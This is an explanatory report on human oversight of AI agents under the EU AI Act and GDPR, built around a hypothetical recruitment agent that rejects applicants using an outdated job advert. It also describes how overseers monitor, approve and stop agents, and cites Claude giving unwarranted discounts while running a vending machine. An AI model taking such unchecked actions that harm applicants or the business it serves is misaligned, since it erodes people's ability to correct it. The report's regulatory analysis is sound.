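# Human oversight of general-purpose AI agents: what the rules require and where people can intervene

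## What an AI agent does, and what it means to oversee one

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system while it is in use and can correct it, stop it or reverse what it did. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

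Much of the thinking behind such rules comes from systems with a clear point of decision, such as credit scoring, where a bank clerk accepts or overrules the score. An AI agent, by contrast, is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions itself, sometimes for hours without human input. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a stream of small actions that may each matter little but can have a severe combined effect.

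### Model, system and agent

A general-purpose AI model is trained to take in text, and often images or sound, and return an output for a wide range of tasks. By itself it cannot send an email. An AI system is the product that a company builds around a model, with an interface, tools and settings. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around GPT models.

An agent is a system with tools that let it act. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and gives running code and sending messages to other agents as examples of actions. EU law has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. *Regulating AI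 Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act, though not necessarily high-risk ones. This classification matters because the EU duty of human oversight applies to systems, not models.

### The working loop

In a hypothetical case, a recruiter gives a general-purpose agent access to her firm's mailbox, calendar and applicant database on a Friday evening. Before going home, she asks it, in a single request, to draw up a shortlist from the 400 people who applied for a sales job, invite ten of them to an interview and reject the rest by Monday.

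*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and an office agent would work in much the same way. The software around the model, which Bolin calls the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of what the agent is allowed to do. It sends these to the model as a prompt. The model may start with a plan, which Codex can keep up to date with a built-in tool. Here the plan might be to read the job advert, score the applications, pick ten, find free slots in the calendar and write to everybody.

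The model then requests a tool call, say to open the first application. It cannot carry out the request itself, so the harness does this, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which uses the result to choose the next step. This allows for oversight, because the harness can hold a requested action until a person approves it. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of another request. The harness treats that message as the end of the turn and returns control to the user. Bolin points out that the message is often not the main output. On Monday the recruiter may find a two-line message on her screen, but the main output is 400 emails and a changed database.

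An agent can also pass parts of a job to sub-agents, each running its own loop. Four of them might score a hundred applications each while the main agent, the orchestrator, collects the scores and picks ten. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this adds a new kind of failure, in which one agent does not pass on information another needs.

If each application and each email takes one tool call, the recruiter's request needs 800 calls before the agent looks at the calendar. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces the record of a long run with a condensed version, part of which is encrypted. By Sunday, the agent may have only the condensed form of a remark in Friday's instructions, and a person following the run could not fully check what the condensed version kept.

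Most runs are much shorter than this. When Anthropic timed its coding agent, Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew, however, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic also mentions systems of several agents that work for hours. The recruiter's weekend is one of these rare long runs, which nobody sits and watches.

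### Why a run is harder to oversee than a single output

Older hiring software would score the 400 applications and give the recruiter a ranked list. Nothing has happened to any applicant yet, and she can still question the list or discard it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), calls this the critical window, when an operator can still review what the system did and step in before its output takes effect. The ranked list has one such window, which stays open until the recruiter acts, but the agent's work has hundreds, and most of them pass while she is asleep.

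The agent's actions also build on one another. Suppose it finds an outdated version of the job advert in the mailbox and applies its requirement of five years' experience, which the firm has since dropped. It could then score applicants consistently and write polite letters, and still reject the wrong people. Nobody would spot the mistake by reading one of the emails. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a real case of this sort, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. One discounted sale would hardly have alarmed anyone, but Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money.

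Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as its example. The share may be higher in other kinds of work, because close to half the sample came from software engineering, where it is often easy to restore an earlier version of a file. In the recruitment run, about half of all tool calls are emails to people outside the firm.

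Finally, the agent's maker never specified this task. The recruiter set the system's purpose in one typed sentence that didn't say what makes a good applicant. A company that sells ranking software knows what its product is for, so it can test it on past applications and tell buyers which scores to treat with caution. The maker of a general-purpose agent has no such knowledge of sales hiring at this firm. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before release cannot make up for this, because developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance.

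Baum and colleagues think it is hard to oversee an agent while it runs. Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She loses the benefit of delegating if she reviews every action, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she is too late to prevent some of the harm. They conclude that much of the oversight has to happen before the run, when a person sets the rules and the conditions under which the agent must ask, and afterwards, when a person inspects what it did.

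The dilemma seems real for that mailbox, where a risky message can appear anywhere among the routine ones, but it is less severe for the recruiter. Opening an application doesn't affect the applicant, and the two kinds of action that do affect applicants happen near the end. She could review all 390 rejections in one sitting before any are sent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends roughly this, and lists batch review among its methods. It acknowledges that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and proposes that they make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

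### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Discussions of oversight rely on three phrases, all of which appear in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the European Commission set up. The "loop" in these phrases is the process that leads to a decision, whether or not an agent is involved.

A person is *in the loop* when the system must wait for her approval at each step. She is *on the loop* when the system goes ahead while she watches and can intervene. She is *in command* when she decides whether to use the system, for what purpose and within what limits, without necessarily following its individual actions. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), illustrates the three roles with an official who signs every benefits decision that an AI system drafts, staff who monitor automated fraud detection, and a public authority that lets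 AI rank its inspections under rules that the authority sets and audits.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates the first two by what happens when the person does nothing. A person in the loop is a gate, so if the recruiter sleeps through Saturday, all 400 emails wait for her. A person on the loop is a switch, so the emails go out while she sleeps. A notice that the emails will leave in ten minutes unless she objects therefore puts her on the loop, even if it looks like a request for approval.

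The same person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless she overrides it. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for her to intervene, though she may be able to adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. So "human in the loop" describes a person's relation to a particular kind of action and conveys little about an agent as a whole. Anthropic found that 73% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", which is a much weaker condition than a person approving each step. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because the Claude model that sorted the calls sometimes detected a human where there was none.

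### Six points at which a person can intervene

It helps to ask when people can step in to oversee an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set up controls before they wrote a prompt, worked out plans with the agent, watched it run and reviewed its work afterwards. The study is good evidence that people do these things, but only weak evidence of how common they are, because 12 of the 17 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

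Stopping an agent deserves a place of its own, since a colleague who notices trouble may have no right to halt the run. Companies outside the firm can act too, at any time. That makes six intervention points, in rough order of time:

| Intervention point | What a person can do | In the recruitment run |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before the run | Restrict access, tools and scope | On Friday the firm lets the agent draft emails but not send them |
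| Approval | Accept or refuse a plan or an action before the agent carries it out | The recruiter checks the scoring criteria, the ten names and the batch of rejections |
| Monitoring | Follow the agent's actions and notice trouble | On Saturday a colleague sees that the agent is working from the old advert |
| Stopping and undoing | Halt the run and reverse its effects where possible | The colleague halts the run after 60 rejections, restores the database and writes to the 60 |
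| Later review | Read the records, find the cause, change the rules | On Monday the firm traces the rejections to the dropped requirement |
| Action by the model's provider or other companies | Restrict or cut off the agent from outside | The email host blocks a sudden burst of messages |

A check at one point does not make up for a missing check at another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that each point gives a person different information and a different workload, so a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later action. For example, a user could reasonably approve the plan "Reject everyone who is not on the shortlist" without knowing that the agent has the wrong shortlist. But asking the user about every detail leads to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many routine requests. If the agent asks for approval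 only after sending the rejections, the exchange is, in the same paper's words, "notification rather than control".

### Who the overseer is

The person overseeing an agent is usually its user. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a double role, because the user wants the agent to finish a job and is also supposed to judge whether each step is accurate and safe. A recruiter who needs a shortlist by Monday, for example, has a reason to let the agent carry on.

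A firm can instead assign oversight to another employee. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary on the AI Act published by In Principle, explains that for high-risk systems the provider must make oversight possible and the deployer must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the example, this person might be someone in human resources who did not write the request and has the right to stop the run.

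The agent's builder decides whether the product has a stop button or an approval step. The builder can also track how the system performs over many tasks and redesign or retrain it, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. This may spare applicants next month, but it comes too late to help those applying this weekend. Where a task passes through sub-agents or several organisations, the Singapore Consensus recommends that whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that hands out the work, keep oversight coherent along the whole chain.

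The model's provider sees the least of the task, unless it also built the agent. Anthropic can follow a session in Claude Code, its own agent, from start to finish. For agents that its customers build, it cannot reliably link separate requests into one session or tell whether a person reviews the results later. To such a provider, the recruiter's weekend could look like several hundred unrelated requests, nearly all of them ordinary.

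One person or company may hold several of these roles, but somebody has to assign them. Gaube and colleagues stress that organisations must designate and train people for oversight, which does not arise incidentally. The recruiter's firm has named nobody for the weekend, so the agent works without an overseer from Friday evening until Monday morning.

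## What the EU AI Act requires, and when it reaches a general-purpose agent

Nobody oversaw the recruiter's agent that weekend. That could breach the AI Act only from 2 December 2027, when the Act's high-risk rules for hiring start to apply. Even then, the agent would have to count as a high-risk AI system, because the oversight duties apply only to those systems.

The Act divides those duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the agent's maker looks like the provider and the recruiter's firm the deployer, though Article 25 can change these roles.

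### What the provider must build

Article 14 is mostly a rule about design. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's online edition, *Article 14*, gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no changes from this year's amendments to the Act.

The aim of oversight, set out in the second paragraph, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. They also have to pay particular attention to risks that persist after they have met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

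Under the third paragraph, the measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For instance, the provider could program the agent to hold all outgoing mail until a person releases it, or instead tell deployers to have a person check every batch of rejections.

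The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What it could mean in the recruitment run |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance | The overseer knows that the agent may pick up outdated documents, and can see which job advert it is using |
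| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong | She does not take a precise-looking score as proof that the agent read the application properly |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She can find out why an applicant scored 41 out of 100 |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can score the applications by hand, change the ten names or withdraw a rejection |
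| (e) Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state | She can stop the run without leaving the applicant database half overwritten |

A safe state is one in which the halt does not itself cause harm. The provider must make all five abilities possible, but none of them requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it.

The fifth paragraph does contain such an obligation, but only for remote biometric identification systems. These identify people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing faces or other bodily features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.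 The Act's drafters therefore included an approval gate, a point at which nothing happens until a person says yes, for these systems but not for hiring. That is a good reason to think that Article 14 otherwise leaves the form of oversight open.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 covers deployers, such as the recruiter's firm. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a deployer must appoint trained overseers with the authority to act, follow the provider's instructions for use, and monitor the system on the basis of those instructions. It must also suspend use when a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights arises. If the agent were high-risk and the rules already applied, the firm would have needed a named overseer for the weekend.

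Gardhouse and colleagues find these duties surprisingly light, given that the deployer is closest to what the system does. The provider must specify oversight measures, but in their view the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to implement complex ones. They describe the monitoring duty as passive observation.

The gap is probably narrower where the instructions are specific. If the provider's instructions require a person to review rejections before the agent sends them, a firm that skips the review is plainly not following the instructions. But a firm told only to use "appropriate supervision" can give a manager the title of overseer and change nothing else. Much therefore depends on how well the instructions fit the task, and the provider of a general-purpose agent doesn't know that the firm is using it for hiring.

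### High risk depends on the intended purpose

A system can become high-risk in two ways under Article 6, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain at length. One is through product law: the system is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. The other is through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, grouped into eight areas:

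- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only the uses that Annex III names within each area count. In employment, these include recruiting or selecting people, in particular placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

Whether a system falls under these uses depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The provider must classify the system before selling it, even if nobody uses it for that purpose.

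This works well enough for software with a fixed job. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine kinds by what they do and matches each kind to the laws it triggers. It classifies an agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection letters as high-risk, but it doesn't classify a coding agent as high-risk as such. A general-purpose agent could do both jobs in one afternoon.

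Whether an AI system that reads CVs is high-risk can depend on how it is used. In its draft, the European Commission places a system that helps an applicant tailor his CV to a vacancy outside the high-risk category, because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees its advice. A system that ranks the finished CV against 399 others is high-risk. The same agent, with the same instructions and sales page, might do both.

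Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can keep its agent out of the high-risk category by describing the agent's purpose differently, or whether authorities may consider how people actually use it. The Commission tries to settle this in its draft.

### The Commission's draft: broad agents are high-risk unless the maker narrows them

The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. For general-purpose systems, the Commission starts with everything the provider has written about the product, including contracts, terms of service and usage policies. If this material presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies in particular where the system's capabilities make high-risk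 uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

An agent can still count as high-risk even if its maker's terms of service exclude high-risk uses. If the launch video shows a manager using the agent to sort job applicants, for example, the Commission would count it as high-risk because the video promotes a use that the terms forbid. Any limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the maker's material.

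DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that the presumption may be hard to rebut. Many providers explicitly advertise their general-purpose products for human resources and recruitment.

Under the European Commission's draft, whether a system is high-risk depends on how the provider presents it, not on capability alone. A footnote on hiring gives the example of software for evaluating tenders, which does not become high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate a bid from a self-employed person. But presentation and capability are hard to separate when an agent's main selling point is that it can do almost any office task.

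The Commission's reasoning contains some tension. It notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside a system's intended purpose, but then relies on foreseeability to widen that purpose. These positions are consistent only if a foreseeable use that the provider never excluded is not misuse. That seems right for the recruiter, since an advert for an all-purpose office agent would not have discouraged what the recruiter did.

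#### Adding a person does not change the classification

According to the Commission's draft, a provider's promise that a human will make the final decision has no effect on whether a system falls under Annex III, because human involvement cannot change the system's purpose. One of the draft's examples is a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, who remain free to override it. The tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decision. Another is a background-check system whose output heavily influences who advances, even though the process formally includes human review.

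Human oversight is thus something a high-risk system must have, and a provider cannot offer it as a reason for leaving the category.

#### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) does let some systems out, even though they fall under Annex III. A provider can claim the exemption if its system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed
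- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment without shaping its outcome

The human role can matter here because it may help show that the system's part is minor. The Commission wants providers to read all four conditions narrowly. Software qualifies if it only schedules interviews, acknowledges applications or files CVs in a searchable database.

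Scoring applicants does not qualify for the exemption, because it shapes the decision and is very likely to be profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as performance at work. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

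The job advert also affects whether the agent is exempt. The Commission would exempt a system that writes an advert from a list of requirements drawn up by a human recruiter, but not one that decides the requirements itself. The recruiter gave her agent no such list, so it had to decide them.

#### Linked agents count as one system

Because small tasks can be exempt, a provider might try to split hiring into many of them. But the Commission treats several AI systems as one when they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. It expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

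None of the four sub-agents that score the recruiter's applications could plausibly be exempt as a filing tool. The sub-agent that looks for free calendar slots is a less clear case. It would be exempt on its own, and the draft keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into the assessment of a case. But the draft also lists being part of an interconnected agentic system as a reason for losing the exemption. The Commission has not yet explained how separate a sub-agent must be when the same orchestrator gives it work and reads its results.

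#### Where the draft stands

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are likely to use them as a starting point. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December, so the May draft remains the best guide to its thinking, though it is too early to know what the consultation will change.

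### The competing reading: the user sets the purpose

*Article 25*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, offers another way to look at the recruiter's request. It lists when somebody other than the original maker becomes the provider. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. A deployer or another third party also becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that the system becomes high-risk.

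On this basis, the maker could argue that it sold a general tool with no hiring purpose, and that the recruiter gave the tool that purpose on Friday evening. Her firm would then be the provider and would have to meet all the requirements in Article 14.

The original maker is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it has to cooperate with the new provider. This year's amendments specify that this includes providing technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The maker does not have to do any of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

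Who has to do what then depends on how the maker presented its agent.

| The maker presents the agent as suitable for | Under the Commission's draft | If the user sets the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Any office task, with no limits | The agent is high-risk when sold. The maker owes Article 14 and the firm owes Article 26 | The firm may become the provider and owe Article 14. The maker must help it comply |
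| Any office task, with a hiring demonstration and one line in the terms excluding high-risk uses | The same, because the demonstration contradicts the line | The firm may become the provider, and the maker will argue that the line frees it from helping |
| Office work other than high-risk uses, stated clearly in all its material | The agent is not high-risk when sold. The firm may become the provider, without help from the maker | The same |

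The best textual argument for the reading that users set a system's purpose is that Article 25 mentions general-purpose systems that are not high-risk. Lawmakers evidently expected some systems to stay outside the high-risk category until somebody repurposed them. But the Commission's draft also leaves room for such systems if their makers consistently exclude high-risk uses, so the wording of Article 25 is not enough to settle which reading is right.

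It is also odd to say that the recruiter modified the intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider intends and has written down. She typed a request into a product that its maker had advertised for requests of every kind, and she neither wrote instructions for use nor sold anything. Article 25 fits much better when a firm configures a general-purpose agent as a hiring assistant, gives it standing instructions and provides it to all its recruiters.

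Article 14 governs how a system is designed, and the provider must comply before anybody uses the system. If the recruiter's sentence made her firm the provider, the firm would have to assess the agent's conformity with the Act between her request and the first tool call. It would also be answerable for an interface it cannot change. Applicants would be no better protected, because the only company able to add a stop button or a hold on outgoing mail would have no duty under Article 14 to do so.

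The main problem with the Commission's reading is its breadth. Almost every general-purpose agent sold without carefully drafted limits would be high-risk for all its customers, most of whom will never use it to hire anybody. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of the high-risk category as limited and proportionate. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, puts the vast majority of systems in use at minimal or no risk. A court might also find that the draft stretches the definition, because a sales brochure that never mentions hiring does not obviously "specify" hiring as a use.

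Makers can also defeat the aim by excluding hiring throughout the documentation while leaving the agent just as able to do it, which is the easiest way to comply. The recruiter's firm would then be in the last row of the table. If it used the agent anyway, it might take on the full duties of a provider, with no documentation from the maker and no control over the design. A maker that excludes hiring on paper might also program its agent to refuse hiring tasks, but the draft's test is based on what the provider's materials say.

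For an agent marketed as able to do anything, the Commission's reading is still more convincing. It puts the duty to design for oversight on the company that can carry it out and that profits from the broad claim. The reading works less well when a provider carefully words an exclusion and customers ignore it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which are meant to explain in more detail when a user becomes a provider. In the meantime, a firm that uses an agent for hiring when the agent's terms clearly forbid it is taking a serious risk, whichever reading prevails.

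### When the duties start, and the missing standard

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, moved both dates. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and produced this timetable:

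| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |

Under the draft guidelines, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after a cut-off date, which the draft still gave as 2 August 2026. This exemption may not last long for agents, because their makers often replace the underlying model, but the draft's general chapters do not discuss whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

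The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. Article 14 specifies what an overseer must be able to do but includes very little about how providers should achieve it. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply that detail in harmonised standards. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard complies with the corresponding part of the Act.

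The standard for human oversight is prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 it was a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. By then, CEN and CENELEC had taken exceptional steps to speed up their work and were aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

The European standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). When the briefing was last updated, on 21 October 2026, they had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems. The oversight standard was among those still in development. If standardisation fails altogether, the Commission can issue binding "common specifications" instead.

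Nobody outside the drafting process knows how well prEN 18229-1 will suit agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 14 must deal with the gap in oversight that long autonomous runs create, and they note that the standards bodies have publicly recognised agents as a distinct challenge. But they also cite a forecast by The Future Society, a policy institute, that the standards will probably not fully address the risks from agents. *Regulating AI Agents* raises doubts about the Act, but two of its three authors work at the institute, so those doubts and the forecast are not independent.

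Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline of more than thirty pages on Article 14 ahead of the harmonised standard. Providers can use it to prepare, but only following a harmonised standard can give them the presumption of compliance.

### Can an agent meet Article 14(4) at all?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the maker of the recruiter's agent could comply even in 2028, and even if everybody agreed that the agent was high-risk. They argue that the five abilities in Article 14(4) presuppose a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents, and they call the underlying assumptions naive.

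One assumption is that people can follow what the system is doing in real time. Agents may work faster than any person can read and may divide a job among sub-agents, while their overseers have a limited understanding of how they reach decisions. Another assumption is that people can halt the system and reverse its actions. For an automatic emergency switch, someone must specify the trigger in advance, which is hard when the agent keeps meeting new situations. Rolling back a run requires a safe state to return to, and some actions leave none. Gardhouse and colleagues add that agent makers depend on information about the underlying model that its developer may not have to disclose in enough detail.

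Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts and nobody can trace how.

The reply starts from Article 14's own wording, which requires measures "commensurate" with risk, autonomy and context, and applies the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". These qualifications would be pointless if the lawmakers had wanted one fixed form of oversight. Baum and colleagues found their proposal for oversight in advance compatible, at least on the face of it, with the measures in Article 14(4). They also argue that if oversight during a run is not effective enough alone, the Act's demand for effectiveness would require providers to design for oversight in advance.

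*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a firm that sent every agent action to a human reviewer would meet the literal requirements of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. In the recruitment run, that would mean more than 800 approvals over a weekend.

This flexibility has limits. "Commensurate with the level of autonomy" can hardly mean that a more autonomous system needs less oversight, so a maker cannot cite its agent's independence as an excuse. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system during the period in which it is in use. Rules that the firm sets on a Friday arguably meet this, because the firm uses the agent for months and a single run is only a small part of that period. But if nobody can step in between Friday evening and Monday morning, nobody can override or stop the agent when the applicants need it. Proportionality might excuse a missing stop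 button in software that sorts files, but probably not in an agent that rejects 390 people. Baum and colleagues themselves present oversight in advance as a complement to oversight during the run.

The objection about halting looks too strong for an agent like the recruiter's. Article 14(4)(e) requires a control that a person can use, and only an automatic switch needs a trigger specified beforehand. The software around the model can stop the agent by blocking its next tool call. Reversing an action is harder, since nobody can unsend a rejection email. A maker can avoid much of that problem by holding such emails until a person releases them, and the firm can still withdraw a decision after the email has gone out.

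The doubt about legibility is more serious. Items (a) and (c) require that the overseer can notice when something is wrong and interpret what the agent produces. If the agent applies the dropped requirement of five years' experience, every score still looks reasonable, and the word "proportionate" doesn't make the error easier to see. The maker could help by making the agent display its scoring criteria before it starts. But only the firm knows that the requirement is out of date, which is why Baum and colleagues ask who should be responsible for oversight in advance. Article 14 places the design duties on the provider and Article 26 leaves the deployer to appoint the people, but neither makes anyone responsible for checking the criteria on Friday.

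## Oversight duties in data protection law and in other countries

The recruiter's firm could be breaking the law well before December 2027, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It covers decisions about people whatever software produces them, whether or not the agent is high-risk and whatever purpose its maker intended. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which here is the firm.

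### When a decision is "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A job rejection should qualify, since recital 71 lists online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

Under the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), a firm can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who just clicks "confirm". Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines were written by the Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced.

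A solely automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. According to the Working Party, the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. A rejected applicant can therefore expect someone at the firm to review the file, rather than just run the agent again and forward the same score.

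### SCHUFA: a score can itself be the decision

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

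The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a controller must comply even if nobody objects.

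After SCHUFA, a human signature at the end of a process is weak evidence that a human decided. But the judgment does not specify how heavily someone must rely on a score, and it concerned two separate companies. If the recruiter's firm bought its scores from an outside screening service, the ruling would apply almost directly. If the firm runs the agent itself, the applicant can hold one organisation responsible for both the score and the rejection. The question is then whether anybody at the firm had a meaningful part in the decision.

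### The recruiter's weekend under Article 22

Nobody took part in the agent's decisions to reject 390 people. The recruiter started the run but had formed no view of any of them. A colleague could have checked the run on Saturday but didn't, and an unused chance to intervene is hardly involvement in the decision.

The firm would also struggle to find an exception. Consent must be freely given, and applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. The Working Party accepted that software may be necessary to draw up a shortlist when an employer has tens of thousands of applications, but the recruiter had 400, which one person could read in a few days. The rejections were therefore probably unlawful, and offering a human review on Monday would not make them lawful, because the right to a review arises only when an exception already applies.

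Suppose instead that the agent holds the rejections until the recruiter has reviewed them in one sitting. If she spends half an hour on all 390, she gives each applicant less than five seconds, which looks like a token gesture. Her review would be much easier to defend if she checked the scoring criteria, noticed the outdated requirement of five years' experience, and then read the borderline applications and a sample of the rest. SCHUFA doesn't settle whether that would be enough.

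Applicants can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice held in 2025 that the controller must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. An applicant with four years' experience could discover the agent's mistake this way, but only after being rejected.

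Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when an agent deletes a company's files or orders the wrong parts, because neither is a decision about a person. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, it does not require a stop button or live monitoring.

### The EU has not adopted the proposed changes

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. This part of the package is separate from the regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that the proposal could make it easier to justify automated decisions by pointing to a contract.

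The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May that member states used in their negotiations, includes the Commission's wording. It would let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The best argument against the recruiter's firm is that a person could have read the 400 applications, and that argument would fail under this wording. Rejected applicants could still demand a human review.

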